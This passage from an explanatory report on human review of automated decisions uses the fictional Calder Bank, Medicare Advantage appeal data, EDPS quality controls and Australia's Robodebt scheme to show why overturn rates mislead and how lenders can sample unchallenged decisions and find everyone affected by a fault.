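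The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service offers more direct testimony that AI-written complaints take longer to handle. It says they often contain fake laws and rulings and increasingly cause delays, Lipson reports in *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*. The effects of longer letters and more of them on staffing would multiply. If the share of decisions challenged rose from 4% to 6% and each review took 105 minutes instead of 90, the lender would need seven reviewers instead of four.

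The extra complaints may still be worth having. Four UK ombudsman schemes upheld between 71% and 86% of complaints in 2024–25, which PHSO's *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* takes as a sign that people are raising real failings. Chatbots may also help people who would otherwise struggle to write a complaint.

A sensible response is to make the letters shorter. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026) suggests that agencies give people a simple prompt to paste into a chatbot, so that it writes a clear complaint in their own voice, stating what happened and what they want. Calder Bank could print a similar prompt in its refusal letters and ask people to attach any documents that show a mistake.

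### Why the overturn rate misleads

The overturn rate is the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes. It is easy to calculate, but both high and low rates can have good or bad causes.

Suppose four lenders each make 60,000 refusals a year, 3,600 of them wrong, and their reviewers never overturn a correct refusal:

| Lender | Reviews | Overturned | Overturn rate | Wrong refusals left standing |
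|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary letters and reviews | 2,400 | 720 | 30% | 2,880 |
| B: hides the way to ask for a review | 600 | 420 | 70% | 3,180 |
| C: makes asking easy | 7,200 | 1,800 | 25% | 1,800 |
| D: reviewers nearly always agree with the software | 2,400 | 120 | 5% | 3,480 |

Lender C corrects the most mistakes, though its overturn rate is unremarkable. Lender B appears to have the worst software because only its most determined customers reach a human reviewer, and most of them are right. Lender D appears to have the best software.

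The ICO advises organisations to monitor the outcomes of reviews, because reviewers often changing decisions may point to a fault in the system. That is good advice, but a service that investigated only high rates of changed decisions would never investigate lender D. A sudden change in the rate for one type of decision is usually more informative than the overall level, if the letters and reviewers have stayed the same.

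### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

The best figures on how few people challenge decisions come from Medicare Advantage. These private plans cover 33 million people under Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. Nearly all members need their insurer's approval before some kinds of treatment. Insurers use AI in some of these decisions, but the figures don't separate those from decisions that people made.

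According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, up from 7.5% in 2019, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those. That works out at roughly 380,000 changed decisions and 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed.

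The figures don't show how many of those 3.6 million unchallenged denials were correct. The 80.7% figure can't be assumed to apply to them, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and KFF points out that some original requests may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later.

The newest figures, for 2025, appear in KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). They cover only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests:

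| Programme | Requests denied | Appealed denials overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, for people on low incomes | 14% | 47% |
| Affordable Care Act marketplace plans | 18% | 43% |

The drop in Medicare Advantage's appeal success rate from 80.7% to 67% may not reflect a real change, because the two analyses cover different insurers and requests. The 2025 rules don't require insurers to publish the number of appeals, so the latest figure for the share of denials that people appeal is still 11.5%, from 2024. Without the number of appeals, readers can't tell whether an insurer that reports a 0% success rate rejected every appeal or received none.

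Medicare Advantage may have the highest overturn rate in the table partly because its insurers review their denials better. If an insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two programmes. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to look more carefully at a denial when they first review it.

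A single average can also hide large differences between types of decision. In the government-run part of Medicare in 2022, patients or providers appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals. For medical equipment, they appealed 1.5% of denials and won 63.9% of the appeals. A bank that combined decisions on loans, credit limits and frozen accounts in one figure could miss a problem in any of them.

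### Sampling the decisions nobody challenged

The service can estimate how often unchallenged decisions are wrong by reviewing a random sample of them. Lender A has 57,600 unchallenged refusals. If its reviewers examine 400 of these, chosen at random, and find that 20 are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%.

A different 400 would have given a slightly different answer. One standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

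[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the error rate in the sample (0.05), n is the sample size (400), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 3.3% to 7.6%.

| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate among unchallenged refusals | 5% | 3.3% to 7.6% |
| Wrong refusals among 57,600 | 2,880 | About 1,900 to 4,400 |

If 30% of the 2,400 requested reviews succeed, they correct 720 refusals. In that case, the lender has missed about four wrong refusals for every one it corrected, and more than two even at the low end of the interval.

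At 90 minutes per case, the sample takes 600 hours, or two thirds of a reviewer's year. A much larger lender could use a sample of the same size, because precision depends almost entirely on how many cases the reviewers examine. Halving the width of the interval would take about 1,600 cases and 2,400 hours.

Estimating the error rate precisely for a small group requires sampling extra cases from it. If 40 of the 400 sampled applicants were self-employed and six of those 40 were wrongly refused, the estimated error rate for self-employed people would be 15%, with an interval from 7% to 29%. The lender could sample another 200 self-employed applicants, as long as it gave them less weight when calculating the overall rate.

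A reviewer has less evidence for the sampled cases than for a requested review. Ruth Palmer sent Imran Shah a bank statement, but people who never complained have sent nothing, and a reviewer who sees only the bank's own file can't discover that a payment went to the wrong account. The lender could write to all 400 people, list the main facts it used and ask whether those facts are right. Some people won't reply, so the estimate will probably still be too low.

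Reviewers' own mistakes also affect the result. If they caught only 40% of wrong decisions and misjudged 2% of correct ones, as in the error model used earlier, a measured error rate of 5% would mean a true rate of about 7.9%. Sampled cases should therefore go to the most careful reviewers, preferably from outside the desk. The reviewers should not see the original outcome, and some approved applications should be mixed in with the sample.

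Sampling supplements review on request. The ICO says spot checks don't satisfy the UK right to human review, because the person affected has to be able to start the process. The 20 people the lender wrongly refused should also get a new decision, even though it found them only while measuring its error rate.

### Quality controls and how people can game them

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, offers a useful list of quality controls. The EDPS wrote it to help EU institutions assess themselves, and says it isn't a formal test of legal compliance. Many items concern staff who supervise software as it runs, but most also make sense for reviewers. Each control can go wrong once people know that managers are watching the number:

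| Control | How a review desk could use it | How people can game it | What would expose this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload limit | No more than four reviews a day | Reviewers take the easy cases and leave the hard ones | The age of the oldest open cases |
| Rotation | Reviewers change product every few months | They swap difficult cases back to a colleague | The name on each closed case |
| Planted errors | Practice cases contain known mistakes | Managers plant obvious errors, or staff learn to spot the tests | Using mistakes from past cases, written up by an outsider |
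| Double review | Two people judge the same file separately | The second asks the first what to write | Locked notes and occasional interviews |
| Log sampling | Auditors check a share of all records | The team picks tidy files or fixes them beforehand | A computer picks the cases, and the system shows later edits |
| Overturn rate | Managers watch for sudden changes | Reviewers make tiny concessions and count them as overturned | Separate counts for full and partial changes |
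| Turnaround time | The desk reports how long cases take | Staff close a case early and open a new one | Counting from the person's first message |

Some of these items conflict. Rotation keeps people alert, but a reviewer who has just learned to read a sole trader's accounts wouldn't use that skill after moving to card fraud. Rotating reviewers between kinds of loan may be enough. The checklist also advises against combining oversight with other tasks. Shah, who divides his week between lending and reviewing, could follow this advice by doing each on separate days.

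Planting errors is the most direct way to measure whether reviewers notice mistakes. The EDPS wants organisations to record how accurately and quickly staff respond, but to plant errors only when this won't affect real people or make staff perform worse. The desk should also include some files without errors, or reviewers could score well by changing everything.

Planted-error results are more reliable for the team than for one person. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the 95% interval for that reviewer's true rate runs from 39% to 78%. Bonuses or discipline based on such a small test would mostly reflect luck. After a failure, the checklist calls instead for analysing the underlying causes.

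If two people judged every requested review, the lender would need eight reviewers instead of four. It could measure consistency with less staff time by giving a random 10% of cases to a second reviewer, which would take 360 hours a year for 240 cases.

Some of the agreement between the two reviewers will be due to chance. If each upholds 70% of refusals, they would agree 58% of the time by chance alone (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If they actually agree in 80% of cases, Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for chance agreement, is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or 0.52. The reviewers have achieved only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance, which would justify clearer guidance on the cases they disagree on.

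The EDPS gives 10% as an example of how much of a log to sample. For the lender, that would be 6,000 decisions, and reviewing them from scratch would take 9,000 hours and ten reviewers, so a 10% sample suits a quicker check. An auditor could use software to confirm that each record has its version numbers, reasons and notice, and keep full reviews for the smaller random sample. The EDPS also wants samples to include favourable decisions. A bank that looked only at refusals wouldn't notice that it was lending to people who couldn't afford the repayments.

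Lender A could also report the share of wrong decisions that its service finds. It corrected 720 wrong refusals and missed an estimated 2,880, so it found 20%. Hiding the review route or agreeing with the software would lower this figure. A manager could still inflate it by choosing lenient checkers for the random sample, which is another reason to have outsiders check it.

### Robodebt: winning appeals while the method continued

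Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an organisation treats each successful appeal as a separate case. From 2015 to 2019, the scheme identified supposed overpayments mainly through income averaging, which spread the annual income in a person's tax records evenly over the year.

Averaging income works badly for anyone whose income varies. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging would show A$1,000 in every fortnight, so the person would appear to have hidden income while on benefits and could receive a demand for money they didn't owe.

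The scheme raised A$1.76 billion in debts against about 526,000 people, according to SBS. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them.

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and many won. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that debts based on averaging were unlawful, and he made four more such rulings that year. The Canberra Times reports that a royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, later counted 431 cases in which averaging left the tribunal unconvinced that the debt was accurate. The minister responsible gave the figure as 424 in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

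The tribunal accepted averaging in another 114 cases, which the department could cite in its favour. But the commission found that those decisions hadn't considered the legal provisions that might make averaging unlawful.

The department didn't appeal against Carney's rulings, but it "felt free to reject the reasoning", in the commission's words, and continued averaging. An appeal would have led to a public ruling, whereas first-level decisions stayed private, so other people with the same kind of debt couldn't learn that the tribunal had rejected it.

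The department's own reviewers didn't fill this gap. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran its internal reviews, admitted to the commission that she had never read a key tribunal ruling that the debts were unenforceable, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). In August 2018, an outside law firm also found the method impermissible in draft advice. Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it, and averaging continued until November 2019, more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling.

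The overturn rate would not have revealed the problem. The Guardian's *Centrelink loses more than one third of debt cases appealed to tribunal* (2017) reported that the tribunal set aside 960 decisions out of 2,699 appeals over welfare debts of all kinds between March 2016 and March 2017. A manager could have read that 36% as a mixture of good and bad individual decisions. Someone had to read the tribunal's reasons to see that one of them applied to every debt based on averaging alone.

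### What the Royal Commission found and what the scheme cost

The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (July 2023) called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission also found that the two departments involved had no system for reviewing tribunal decisions, learning from them or bringing important ones to senior officials.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) included such a system and the publication of significant first-level rulings among its 57 recommendations. It also recommended that the government consider a body with power to audit automated decisions, and that officials stop collecting a debt while someone is disputing it, where the law allows.

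Compensation took much longer than the scheme itself. A first settlement, in 2020, was worth A$1.2 billion, according to The New Daily. In June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved a further A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). In September, Parliament passed the *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (OPAX, 2026) to protect the payments. People should receive them by the end of the year, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

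SBS News puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the A$1.76 billion in debts it had raised. Some people went without food, and some died by suicide.

Later evidence suggests that other agencies were still slow to learn from appeals. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined four Australian agencies whose decisions often reach the tribunal. Most had no agency-wide approach to improving their decisions after a loss, and they learned particularly little from cases they settled. The Ombudsman recommended quarterly reports to senior executives on overturn rates, settlements and common themes.

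Calder Bank should count settlements for the same reason. If it offered £200 to everyone who complained about a particular fee, it might never receive a ruling against the fee and could report an overturn rate of zero.

### From one successful challenge to everyone affected

When a reviewer overturns a decision, they should record whether the same fault could have affected anyone else. "Don't know" should be an allowed answer, and it should send the case to an analyst. The decision records then make it possible to search for other people:

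| Fault found in one review | People to look for | Part of the record to search |
|---|---|---|
| A card company lost a payment | Applicants with a missed payment from that company at that time | The bureau's reply |
| The bank used another person's file | Applicants with similar names or addresses | Inputs and sources |
| The scorecard mishandles self-employment | Self-employed people scored by that version | Factor values and system version |
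| A lending rule is unlawful | Everyone refused under it | Rule version |
| A reviewer misunderstood a policy | Everyone whose case that person reviewed | Human actions |

Some successful challenges don't need a search. If Shah had made an exception because one of Palmer's customers had collapsed, that reason would have applied only to Palmer. But the actual reason was that the card company had credited Palmer's payment to someone else, which might well have happened to other people.

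Suppose the card company investigates and finds that a software fault misdirected 1,900 payments that week. Calder Bank searches its refusals since March and finds 64 other applicants with a missed payment reported by that company. Some of them did miss a payment, so the bank asks the company to check each one. The company confirms that 41 had paid.

The bank then reruns those 41 applications without the false entry, using the scorecard and pass mark from the day of each refusal. Seventeen pass, and a reviewer checks whether each of those applicants can afford the loan. At 90 minutes each, the checks take about 26 hours, less than a week's work for one person.

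The bank should write to the 17 with an offer rather than wait for them to complain or apply again. The other 24 would still be refused, but their letters may have given a false reason, so they need a corrected explanation. The bank should also check decisions other than refusals, since the same entry could have led to a smaller loan or a lower credit limit.

An offer may come too late for some people. Suppose one of the 17 had borrowed £9,000 elsewhere for three years at 2% interest a month, when Calder Bank would have charged 1%. They would repay £54 a month more, or about £1,950 over the whole loan. If the bank paid that difference, the applicant would be roughly where a correct decision would have left them. The bank and the card company can settle afterwards which of them should bear the cost.

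A larger fault would need a quicker first step. If a search found 8,000 people, the bank could immediately stop using the faulty rule, halt any debt collection that depended on it, and review a random 100 cases to see how many decisions would change. It could then reopen cases, starting with people still losing money. The sample would also reduce the risk of one mistaken reviewer setting off an expensive correction, because it would show whether the fault was real before the bank reopened thousands of cases.

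The bank needs a policy for faults it disputes. If an ombudsman or court rejects a lending rule, the bank should either change the rule for everyone or contest the ruling openly by a fixed date. It should not just pay the person who complained and keep applying the rule to others. The lending department can argue its case, but the risk committee should see the full ruling, since a summary by the department might leave out findings against it.

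The service should report how many confirmed faults led to a completed search and how long each search took. Managers can game this measure by defining a fault too narrowly. If the lending department recorded Palmer's case as "one missing payment, now corrected", it could close the search the same day without listing anyone else. Someone outside the department should therefore describe the fault and decide whom to look for.
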